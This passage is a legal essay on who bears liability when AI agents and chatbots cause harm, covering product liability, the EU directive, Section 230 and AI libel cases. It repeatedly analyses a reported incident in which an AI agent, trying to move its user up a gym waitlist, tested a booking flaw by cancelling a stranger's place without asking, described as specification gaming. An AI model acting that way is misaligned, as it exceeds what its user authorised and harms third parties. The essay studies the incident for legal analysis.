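|---|---|---|
| He authorised the removal | Very unlikely | Arguable |
| The agent is like an employee | Probably liable | Almost certainly liable |
| The agent is like a contractor | Not liable for its methods | Not liable for its methods, but perhaps for his own request |
| He was careless | Weak case | Stronger case |

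A reasonable assistant wouldn't think that a request to book a class included cancelling someone else's place. A request to move to the top of the list is harder to interpret. It could hardly succeed unless other people lost out, but a sensible assistant might have phoned the gym or replied that it couldn't be done. If Andrew had known that the removal was the only method available and had told the agent to go ahead, he would have authorised it.

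If the agent counts as an employee, the exact instruction matters less, because employers are liable for unauthorised acts that employees commit while doing their jobs. The agent removed the stranger while working on Andrew's bookings. On the first version, Andrew's best defence would be that the agent was experimenting with the system and not acting for him. The Next Web's account partly supports this, because it describes the cancellation as part of a test.

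Under Yao's test, the classification also depends on what Andrew had asked for. If he had asked to reach the top, removing the person there was a direct means to his goal, so this was joint planning. If he had asked only for bookings, someone would have to check the log to see whether the agent was testing the system to get him a place. This was still joint planning if it was, and drift if it wasn't. In either case, the agent affected a stranger without asking for confirmation, and Yao would look first at the companies or programmers who could have required it to ask.

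The result under ratification is the same in both versions. Andrew told the agent to undo the removal, which is good evidence that he didn't approve of it, and he stayed in third place only because the attempt failed. If he had thanked the agent and kept the place, a court could have found that he adopted the removal as his own.

The case that Andrew was careless depends partly on what he knew. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he works for an Australian AI company, so a court might expect him to know better than most gym members that an agent can take an unexpected route to a goal. That would count against him most if he had already asked to jump the queue.

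## Product liability and the developer as manufacturer

A car's owner decides where it goes and keeps whatever it earns as a taxi. If the brakes fail because the factory assembled them badly, the manufacturer is still liable to the people who get hurt. In 1916 New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Courts later extended this protection to people who had not bought the product, as Florida's Supreme Court did for bystanders in 1976.

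Cars are therefore a counterexample to the view that the owner alone should be liable. A car's owner may also be liable for driving carelessly or never having the brakes checked, but that doesn't release the manufacturer from liability. The user of a commercial AI agent has less control over the product than a car owner does, because the developer keeps the model.

Product liability law also ties liability to benefit. Herbosch quotes an argument in the notes to the Restatement (Third) of Torts for putting the loss on the manufacturer "who created the risk and reaped the profit". The manufacturer profits from selling the product, regardless of who owns what the product makes. An oven's manufacturer is liable if the oven explodes, even though the bakery owns the bread.

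### Three kinds of defect

A victim usually has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. US law recognises manufacturing, design and warning defects.

Suppose a user tells a household agent to cut her heating bill. The agent switches the heating off during a freeze, a pipe bursts, and water does $20,000 of damage to the flat below. The downstairs neighbour wants to sue the agent's developer.

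A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care, so liability is truly strict. A corrupted installation that made one customer's agent ignore the thermometer would be an easy case. The case is harder if every copy of the agent would have done the same. If the developer's own documents say that the agent must not damage property, the neighbour could argue that the agent departed from its intended design. The developer would reply that it shipped exactly the model it had trained.

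Herbosch thinks that whether bad training data is a manufacturing defect or a design defect depends on what counts as the product. If the product is only the finished model, training data is like an ingredient, and bad data is like contaminated flour in a loaf. If the product includes the training process, the choice of data is part of the design. He favours treating bad data as a manufacturing defect, but acknowledges that there is no established case law for this.

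Even that change might not help the neighbour. The data could have been accurate, and the agent might have learned to ignore side effects because training rewarded it only for saving energy. Herbosch would consider extending the rule to "inadequate training" in general. But a court would then need some idea of what adequate training would have been, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

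In design defect cases, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Suppose 50,000 homes use the heating agent, and it causes 40 floods a year that do $800,000 in damage. A rule that keeps every home above 10°C would cut this to five floods and $100,000. If the rule cost $50,000 a year and prevented $700,000 in damage, the developer would struggle to defend leaving it out.

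The developer could prevent the last five floods by having people watch every home around the clock, for $10 million a year. The test doesn't require this, so the five remaining neighbours probably have no design claim. This test is close to negligence, although people often describe product liability as strict.

Victims may also find it hard to prove that the developer should have anticipated a particular failure. Herbosch gives the example of a self-driving car. After almost any crash, it looks as if the developer could easily have tested for that scenario, but beforehand there were countless scenarios to choose from. This is less of a problem if a general safeguard would have prevented the harm. If the agent should have asked before making any change that could damage a building, the neighbour doesn't have to show that the developer should have anticipated damage to this particular pipe.

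Other courts apply the consumer-expectation test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. A jury could easily decide that consumers don't expect a heating assistant to let their pipes freeze. Their expectations are harder to determine for an agent that has been on sale for two months and can use any program on a computer. Companies can also lower expectations by telling customers what might go wrong.

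A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. A developer normally has to warn the buyer or user, not everyone the product might injure. A notice that the agent may turn off the user's heating could help the developer's defence and strengthen a claim that the user was careless, but the downstairs neighbour would never see it. If a cheap temperature limit would have prevented the flood, a court shouldn't accept the notice as a substitute.

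### Misuse and modification

Manufacturers have to plan for some misuse. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though its maker intended it for sitting. Developers of AI agents can likewise foresee vague instructions. A user who writes "cut my bill as much as you can" hasn't misused a heating agent, because the developer sells it to interpret requests like this.

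If she switched off the temperature limit after a clear warning, the developer would have a better defence, but a court might still divide the damages if the developer had made the limit too easy to remove. Herbosch notes that Tesla has blamed a driver's negligence in a case over a crash involving its driver-assistance software. But he doubts that a user's carelessness will usually release a developer completely, because US law can treat enabling someone else's carelessness as a wrong in itself.

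A manufacturer can also argue that someone substantially changed the product after it left the factory. A garage that removes a car's airbags creates a danger that the carmaker didn't. With AI, a deployer might retrain a model, remove its safety instructions or connect it to new tools. Retraining that stops a model from refusing harmful requests is a strong example of substantial modification, but connecting it to a calendar is a weak one if the developer sells the model for use with other software.

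A product liability claim normally requires that the defect existed when the product reached the buyer. This rule suits a product that stays the same after sale, such as a toaster, better than an agent that adapts to its user or receives monthly updates. A developer that hosts the model and sends the update itself has little basis for blaming the customer for the change.

### Is an AI agent a product?

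Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often refused to apply it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten a poisonous mushroom and needed liver transplants. The court treated the book's paper and binding as a product, but not the information in it. Other courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, reasoning that pilots use them more like a compass than a book.

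Developers can also argue that they provide a service rather than a product, because a subscriber pays for access to a model on someone else's computers and never receives a copy. Herbosch finds this argument strongest when the developer runs the system itself, but he expects courts to classify AI agents as products anyway. Florida applies strict liability to companies that lease out defective goods, so a claim can sometimes succeed without a sale.

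Product liability should be easier to apply to an agent's actions than to its outputs. An action such as switching off a boiler doesn't convey ideas, but a report that recommends a dangerous drug dose does, so it looks more like the mushroom encyclopedia. Only outputs can be owned, so product liability is strongest for actions, in which nobody holds any rights.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

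The best-known US ruling on whether an AI system can be a product concerns the chatbot app Character.AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on the app. Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, so at that stage the court had to assume that her factual allegations were true.

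In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. It held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about both, and the defects she alleged were that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these design choices.

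The court relied partly on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone who blamed the app for distracting the driver. The judge in that case treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim concerned how the app worked, not what it expressed. That distinction is clear enough for an age check but less clear for mannerisms such as stuttering and saying "Uhm", which are design choices that exist only as words.

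The ruling on Google matters for agents built by several companies. A component maker is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration caused the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and supplied the specialised computing the chatbot needed. The court found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed. It added that Google would not have been a component manufacturer if the chatbot had merely used technology Google had published for everyone.

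She could also pursue claims for negligence, failure to warn and unjust enrichment (a claim to recover benefits a defendant has unfairly kept). The court's reasoning on defects didn't depend on who owned the text of the conversations.

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective. The court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Dawn reported that the settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the terms were not public. The earlier ruling shows that a chatbot claim can survive an early challenge in one federal court, but it doesn't bind other courts. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early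 victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is trying to sell its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It owed more than $50 million, and Disney made an opening bid of $20 million, Law360 reported in *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause. The company blamed high development costs, according to Law360, but cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted by Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Either way, someone with a new claim against such a company would have good reason to look for a solvent component maker to sue.

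### The suits against OpenAI

Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a "dangerous public nuisance". In one of them, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn users of its dangers. OpenAI denies causing his death and has argued that he misused the product, partly by breaking its terms.

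These are the parties' claims, and by early December 2026 no court had found ChatGPT defective in a reported judgment in these cases. OpenAI's defence is an example of a developer using its contract in a product case. A ban in the terms may be evidence that a use was improper, but it doesn't make the use unforeseeable. If a company knows that many teenagers use its chatbot in a forbidden way, the ban may show that it foresaw the danger.

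### The EU's new directive

EU legislation has settled several points that US courts are still working out. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A model placed on the market before that date stays under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

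The directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It excludes information as such, so an e-book's contents aren't a product. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. The UK still uses its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old directive and doesn't mention software.

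A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. That description closely fits an agent that finds its own route to a goal. The victim must still prove a defect, but the manufacturer has a weak defence if it argues only that it didn't expect the agent's behaviour.

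Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for defects that appeared only after a product left their control. Under the directive, a developer still has control if it can supply updates, as companies that host agents can. The developer could then be liable for a bad update, or for failing to provide one needed for safety. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability.

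The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the defendant refuses, if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

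A developer can't use its contract to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. The €100 floor in Anthropic's European liability cap would therefore be irrelevant if a defective Anthropic agent injured a subscriber in Lyon. The developer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge couldn't have revealed the defect while the product was under its control, although member states can restrict this defence.

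The directive's biggest limitation is the type of loss it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, and pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from one of the covered kinds of damage.

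| What a defective agent does | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Switches off the heating and floods the neighbour's home | Yes, for the damaged property |
| Permanently deletes a family's photographs | Yes, for the destroyed data |
| Wipes a supplier's order records | No, the claimant is a business |
| Cancels a stranger's trade fair | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Removes a stranger from a gym waitlist | No, there is no covered damage |

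Much of what agents do involves bookings, purchases and business records, so many of their mistakes will fall outside the directive. The victims would have to rely on contract, negligence or other national law. US product liability law generally doesn't cover pure economic loss either. Whether deleted records count as damaged property can decide a case. The supplier that lost $100,000 when a bookkeeping agent wiped its records might have no product claim in either the EU or the US.

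### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, which a nonprofit is relying on to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, makes a narrower change. It bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously but leaves others open, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, as Baker McKenzie explains. In a Californian court, the heating agent's developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model made its own decision, but it could still argue that the pipe was already cracked, that nobody could have foreseen the flood, or that the user had disabled the temperature limit.

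A developer could use the foreseeability defence to bring back part of the banned autonomy defence, by arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the agent's conduct because the agent devised the plan itself. A court would have to decide whether this is a real argument about foreseeability or the autonomy defence in different words. The developer's position is weaker if, as Herbosch argues, the victim has to show only that the general category of harm was foreseeable. Property damage is a foreseeable result of letting software control a boiler, even if the exact sequence of events isn't.

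AB 316 also doesn't specify how the developer, deployer and user should divide a loss. Baker McKenzie therefore expects the law of defects, component parts and warnings to be important in California.

### Does the law need refinement or replacement?

Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that agents are enough like ordinary products for existing law to handle them with targeted changes. The developer chooses the training data, model design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety across its customers through the price. This usually makes it the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Users should bear more responsibility the better they understand the risks. A doctor who blindly follows a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate has made an informed choice, but a passenger in a self-driving car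 can't assess the thousands of situations the car might encounter.

Herbosch also thinks the law can handle uncertainty about causes. If even a careful developer's agent would sometimes have made a harmful mistake, the victim can't prove that better training would have prevented this one. Courts face the same difficulty when a doctor fails to give a treatment that only sometimes works. Some courts award damages for the lost chance, so a patient who lost a 30% chance of avoiding a $100,000 harm receives $30,000. Herbosch would extend this approach to AI.

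Herbosch's proposals would change the law more than the word "refinement" suggests. He concludes that developers should generally be strictly liable to people who never chose to rely on an agent, and that present law falls short of this. Treating poor training as a manufacturing defect would therefore make developers liable in many cases where they now have a defence of reasonable care. Even if the proposals use the terms of existing doctrine, they would shift substantial costs to developers.

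He makes an exception where an AI system benefits people who don't pay for it, as a safer car benefits other road users. Making the developer pay for all the harm when it captures only part of the benefit could discourage useful products, so he would have society absorb some of the cost. His reasoning resembles the version of the pairing claim in which whoever bears the liability should get a matching share of the value, but it doesn't require giving the developer any rights in the output.

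The argument from continuity also depends on what agents can do. Herbosch limited his analysis to systems that perform specific tasks, and accepted that far more autonomous ones might cause unforeseeable kinds of harm. Agents now carry out long and varied projects, so that limit matters more than it did in 2025. Foreseeability may therefore sometimes be hard to establish, though this doesn't show that courts need an entirely new body of law.

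Ryan Calo predicts that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on makers of AI they consider useful, which leaves open whether strict liability would be better policy. The traditional rule for abnormally dangerous activities supports his prediction, since courts applying it consider an activity's value to the community. They are unlikely to see an agent that books appointments as comparable to blasting with dynamite. Calo also told Axios that negligence can still lead companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

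Calo and Herbosch could both be right, because courts could reject a general rule of strict liability for AI and still apply strict liability to manufacturing defects. The disagreement would then be over how many of an agent's failures count as manufacturing defects, and Calo's prediction suggests judges will be reluctant to expand that category very far.

### The gym booking as a product case

In the Melbourne case, an ordinary product claim by the stranger would fail at the start because losing first place on a waitlist is neither an injury nor damage to property. But if the same agent, working through the same layers of software, had removed a patient from a clinic's waitlist and the delay had made her illness worse, she would have a physical injury, and the question of defect would matter.

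Her best argument against Anthropic would concern what Claude did after finding the flaw. In its message to Andrew, quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent said it had tested whether it could cancel other people's reservations "with the person in waitlist position #1". A reasonable alternative design would have reported the missing check without testing the flaw on a real person. The ASD classed the episode as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. The ASD's guidance had already warned about this, so Anthropic would struggle to argue that this type of behaviour was unforeseeable.

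Anthropic could respond that security researchers need models that can test for flaws, and that one incident doesn't show how often Claude does this without permission. The patient would need test results or logs from other users to compare Claude with a safer design. Under the consumer-expectation test, she could make the simpler argument that few people expect a booking assistant to experiment on strangers.

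Her case is harder because Claude was one component of the agent, which Andrew had assembled by combining it with OpenClaw, somebody else's free software. By the reasoning in *Garcia*, Anthropic would be liable if Claude itself was defective and caused the harm, or if Anthropic had substantially participated in integrating it into OpenClaw. The press reports give no sign that Anthropic participated in the integration. It sells a model that works with many programs, much as a tyre company sells tyres that fit many cars.

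Anthropic would probably blame OpenClaw, the software layer above Claude, because Claude couldn't have cancelled anything unless OpenClaw had passed on its command. OpenClaw could have asked Andrew to confirm any action affecting someone else, which is a plausible and perhaps inexpensive alternative design. But US strict product liability generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, so it may not reach volunteers who publish code for free. The EU directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The patient might still have a negligence claim against the programmers, but it would help only if the patient could identify those responsible and they had money to pay damages.

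Andrew is more like someone who fits a powerful engine to a go-kart than someone who buys a car. If he had disabled a safeguard, Anthropic could argue that he had substantially modified the product. Its argument is weaker if it rests only on his connecting Claude to OpenClaw, because Anthropic offers its model for use with other companies' tools. The EU directive wouldn't normally make him liable as a manufacturer for an agent he put together for private use, though he could still be liable for carelessness.

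The booking software was a product too, and its failure to check who was cancelling a place was the easiest flaw to fix. In a US state that divides damages by fault, that flaw could greatly reduce Anthropic's share. Under the EU directive, if Claude was defective, the patient could recover her full loss from Anthropic despite the booking company's mistake. Anthropic would then have to seek a contribution from that company.

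## Platform immunity and whose words an output is

When harm comes from words, a US company may have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 federal law protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post. If a man falsely accuses his neighbour of theft on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but not Meta.

An AI developer could try to use this defence by arguing that an output is the user's own content, which the developer merely carried. If courts agreed, the user's ownership would free the developer from all liability, as the strongest version of the pairing claim requires.

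### Why Congress protected online services

US libel law traditionally treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper can be liable for a libel in a reader's letter it prints, but a bookshop is liable for a libel in a book only if it knew or should have known about it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop. CompuServe won because it hadn't reviewed the newsletter at issue and had no reason to know what was in it.

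Its competitor Prodigy advertised itself as a family-friendly service. It had content guidelines, screened posts for offensive words, and appointed people who could delete posts. After an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court held that Prodigy's moderation made it a publisher.

After these two rulings, a service that ignored its forums faced less legal risk than one that removed most of the abuse but missed a post. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote section 230 to fix this. One part protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Another part, section 230(c)(1), protects them when they leave material up, and an AI developer would need this second protection.

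### What a company has to show

A company can rely on section 230(c)(1) only if it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", a term that covers almost any website or app. A chatbot that people use over the internet would probably qualify.

For immunity to apply, the lawsuit must also treat the company as the "publisher or speaker" of some information. A libel claim does this, but a claim that the company broke a specific promise to a customer usually doesn't.

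Finally, the information must come from "another information content provider". Congress defined such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because of the words "in part", a post can have two creators, and a service that helped create it can't claim immunity under section 230 just because the user created it too.

Section 230 has an exception for federal intellectual property claims, so a developer couldn't use it against a photographer who sues over a copied picture. In California and other western states, that exception doesn't extend to state-law rights in a person's name and likeness, as a federal judge in the Northern District of California explained in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* (2026).

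Almost every service changes its users' posts in some way, such as by choosing the font, so courts need a test for when a service has helped create them. The leading test comes from a 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a site for people looking to share a home. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it matched them on the answers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that section 230 didn't protect the site for asking those questions, because it had contributed materially to the alleged housing discrimination. The court held that section 230 did protect the site for what users wrote in a blank box, where they could write whatever they liked.

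Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help with an online review of her builder. She types that he stole her deposit, which is false, and the assistant only corrects her spelling. The assistant's developer has a good argument for immunity, because she supplied the libel. That argument is much weaker if she types only that the job finished late and asks for something stronger, and the assistant adds that he stole her deposit.

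### Why owning the review doesn't settle who wrote it

Under the standard terms, she gets the same rights in both reviews, so ownership can't explain why the developer's position is weaker in the second case.

Even as worded, the terms don't help the developer much. OpenAI assigns users whatever interest it has in the output, and that clause would be pointless if the output could never have originated with OpenAI. Assigning rights also doesn't change who created something, just as a journalist who sells a magazine the copyright in a libellous article still wrote it.

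OpenAI has nevertheless used ownership as part of its defense in court. When the radio host Mark Walters sued it for libel, OpenAI cited its terms to describe ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool" that helps users create "content owned by the user", according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT hadn't published anything, since a libel must reach someone other than its target. Although it wasn't invoking section 230, it was making the same inference from owning words to being responsible for them.

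### The case for immunity

A better argument for immunity is that a model produces nothing until a user prompts it, and the same model can write a wedding speech or a libel. Developers can compare it with other neutral tools that courts have protected. In 2016, for example, a federal appeals court held Google immune over a search result that made a man look like a sex offender by running together text from two different cases. Google's software had shortened the text but hadn't written any of it.

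The comparison is most persuasive when the user works hard to get a harmful result, for example by bypassing a model's safeguards to make it accuse a teacher of abuse.

As with copyright, liability might also lead developers to block too many lawful uses. To avoid libel claims, a developer might stop its model from discussing anyone accused of wrongdoing. There is some evidence for this. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT cut off its answers when it reached certain people's names, and some of those people had earlier complained about false outputs. In a dispute over Minnesota's law against apps that make fake nude images, xAI told a court that it would suspend features for users in the state because it feared fines (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). Whether that would block too much depends on what else people could do with those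 features.

Immunity also saves money by ending weak cases early. That benefit shrank in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal a judge's refusal to apply section 230. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns of long, costly litigation for both small and large services. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) is equally critical. Even an AI developer with a good immunity defence might therefore have to pay for a trial before an appeals court considers it.

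### The case against

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote section 230, both reject immunity for what AI models write. Cox thinks a company qualifies for immunity only if it didn't help create the content at issue, according to a Reason article on section 230 and AI. Wyden has said much the same. What legislators say decades later doesn't bind a court, but their reading fits the statute's words "in whole or in part".

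In 2023, the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked at the hearing that an AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* interprets this as suggesting that chatbots would be unprotected. But Gorsuch was setting up a question about recommendations, and the Court resolved the case without interpreting section 230.

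OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework", according to Semafor.

Developers could argue that a model only recombines other people's writing from its training data. The *Daily Journal*'s *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false claim didn't exist anywhere before the chatbot made it. The defense might fail even when the facts came from elsewhere. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was at least partly responsible for creating the dossiers it sold about people.

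The concern that led to section 230 is also less relevant here. A developer can't read every output, just as Prodigy couldn't read every post that strangers wrote, but the developer trained the system that writes the outputs and can retrain it.

### Two rulings about fake investment ads

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco ruled in two cases against Meta over fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. The ads drew people into WhatsApp groups, where scammers promoted nearly worthless Chinese shares.

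The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* were financial professionals whose names and faces the scammers had used. They argued that Meta helped develop the ads by using algorithms to show them to more people. Seeborg held that section 230 barred most of their claims, because the scammers alone had created the false endorsements and Meta's tools were content-neutral.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's generative AI had written parts of the ads. Meta again argued that its tools were neutral. Seeborg pointed to an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool repeated that phrase and generated new lines, including one promising steady weekly income from a "proven system". Scammers may have inspired such language, he wrote, but it "is still the creation of Meta". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated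 Ads* (2026) reprints much of the opinion.

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call this part of the ruling unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, says it should worry many company boards. The ruling is the closest a US court has come to deciding whether section 230 covers AI output. Like the *Garcia* ruling, though, it rested on unproven allegations and doesn't bind other courts.

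Seeborg still dismissed the case in June, because a federal statute bars many class actions that use state law to allege false statements in securities sales. The investors had avoided section 230 by arguing that Meta helped make the false statements, and that argument brought them within the securities statute. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes this as a familiar pattern in the Ninth Circuit. As of early December 2026, no federal appeals court appears to have ruled on generative AI and section 230.

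If other courts follow Seeborg, a single company could be immune for some words on a page and liable for others. Lawfare gives the example of people on X who reply to a post by asking the chatbot Grok whether the post is true. The post is a user's speech, but the answer comes from the service itself. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that a platform may keep its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts but lose it when the AI enhances or rewrites them.

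### Libel cases in the US

Walters's case ended without a decision on section 230. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that did not involve Walters, and ChatGPT wrongly described him as a defendant accused of fraud. According to Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the answer was false and that its terms warned users about errors. A Georgia court let the case continue in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

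The court found that, given ChatGPT's warnings and what the journalist already knew, a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault and had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages. None of these findings depends on who owned the answer. They would be much less help to a developer whose model told thousands of people a falsehood they believed.

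The activist Robby Starbuck makes stronger allegations in a pending case against Google. Claims Journal (2026) reported that he accuses the company's chatbot Bard of spreading false accusations of sexual assault, linking him to a white supremacist and offering arguments for executing him. On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, which she called "a new frontier for defamation law" (*Starbuck v. Google*, 2026).

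In *Can AI Libel You*, the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer argue that section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. They also discuss Delaware's unusually permissive rules for starting a case, so Starbuck's early success against Google is little evidence that he will win. If the court treats him as a public figure, he will have to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That is hard to prove when Google's employees may never have seen the statements, unless he or someone else had already told the company about the problem.

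### The German ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Germany has no equivalent of section 230, but its courts had long held that a search engine that merely listed other people's pages was liable only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results.

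A court held Google directly liable for summaries that falsely linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026), the court found that the system had reorganised its sources into a new account instead of just listing them, and had made claims that appeared on none of the cited pages. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so the statements were Google's own.

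The court also thought search engines deserved lenient treatment because nobody could use the internet without them, while summaries were merely convenient because the links already let people find what they need. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes another reason, that treating summaries like search results would leave the victims without any remedy. The publishers couldn't usefully sue a source website that hadn't made the false claim.

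Google argued that users could check the sources. The Georgia court had given weight to a similar point in Walters's case, where the journalist had seen warnings and soon doubted the answer. The Munich court, by contrast, found that an overview looks complete and carries no visible warning.

The order forbids Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. It is a temporary injunction, and Google said it would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's defence that overviews, like ordinary search results, can occasionally miss context. No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached broadly similar conclusions under other branches of German law, and the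 Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice.

German lawyers describe what Google did as making the content "one's own", in a sense unrelated to property. The court needed to find only that Google's system had composed the summaries, not that Google held any rights in them.

Obeying the ruling could be expensive. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) estimates that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second, based on its five trillion searches a year and tests that found mistakes in about 10% of overviews. The estimate is too high if many searches produce no overview, and most errors defame nobody. But at that rate, even one libel per million errors would mean more than a thousand libels a day. Schneier would welcome the pressure on Google to make its summaries more accurate.

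### Claiming the words as free speech

An AI company can also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its model's output as speech. Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia*, a case over a teenager's suicide. The judge wrote that its lawyers "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", but she left room to reconsider. Semafor reported that the company had also raised section 230, while a commentator told Fortune (2025) that it hadn't. The court didn't rule on section 230. According to Security Management, the Munich court also denied free-speech protection to Google's overviews because they come from an algorithm and don't express a person's opinion.

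Even if output does count as speech, the defence has limits. Newspapers have free-speech rights and still lose libel cases.

A company that claims an output as its own protected speech weakens its defense under section 230, which covers only somebody else's content. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied this reasoning to TikTok, whose algorithm had recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting it. The court held that section 230 didn't protect the recommendations because they were TikTok's own expression. Seeborg, following Ninth Circuit cases, took a different view of algorithms in *Suddeth*.

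OpenAI called output the user's content in Walters's case, and Character Technologies called output protected speech in *Garcia*. These are different companies, so neither contradicted itself. One company could consistently hold both positions by saying that users are responsible for particular answers, while its own speech consists of general choices, such as which topics the model refuses to discuss. But its free-speech defense would then cover only those choices, and libel claims concern particular answers.

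### When should the user answer for a false output?

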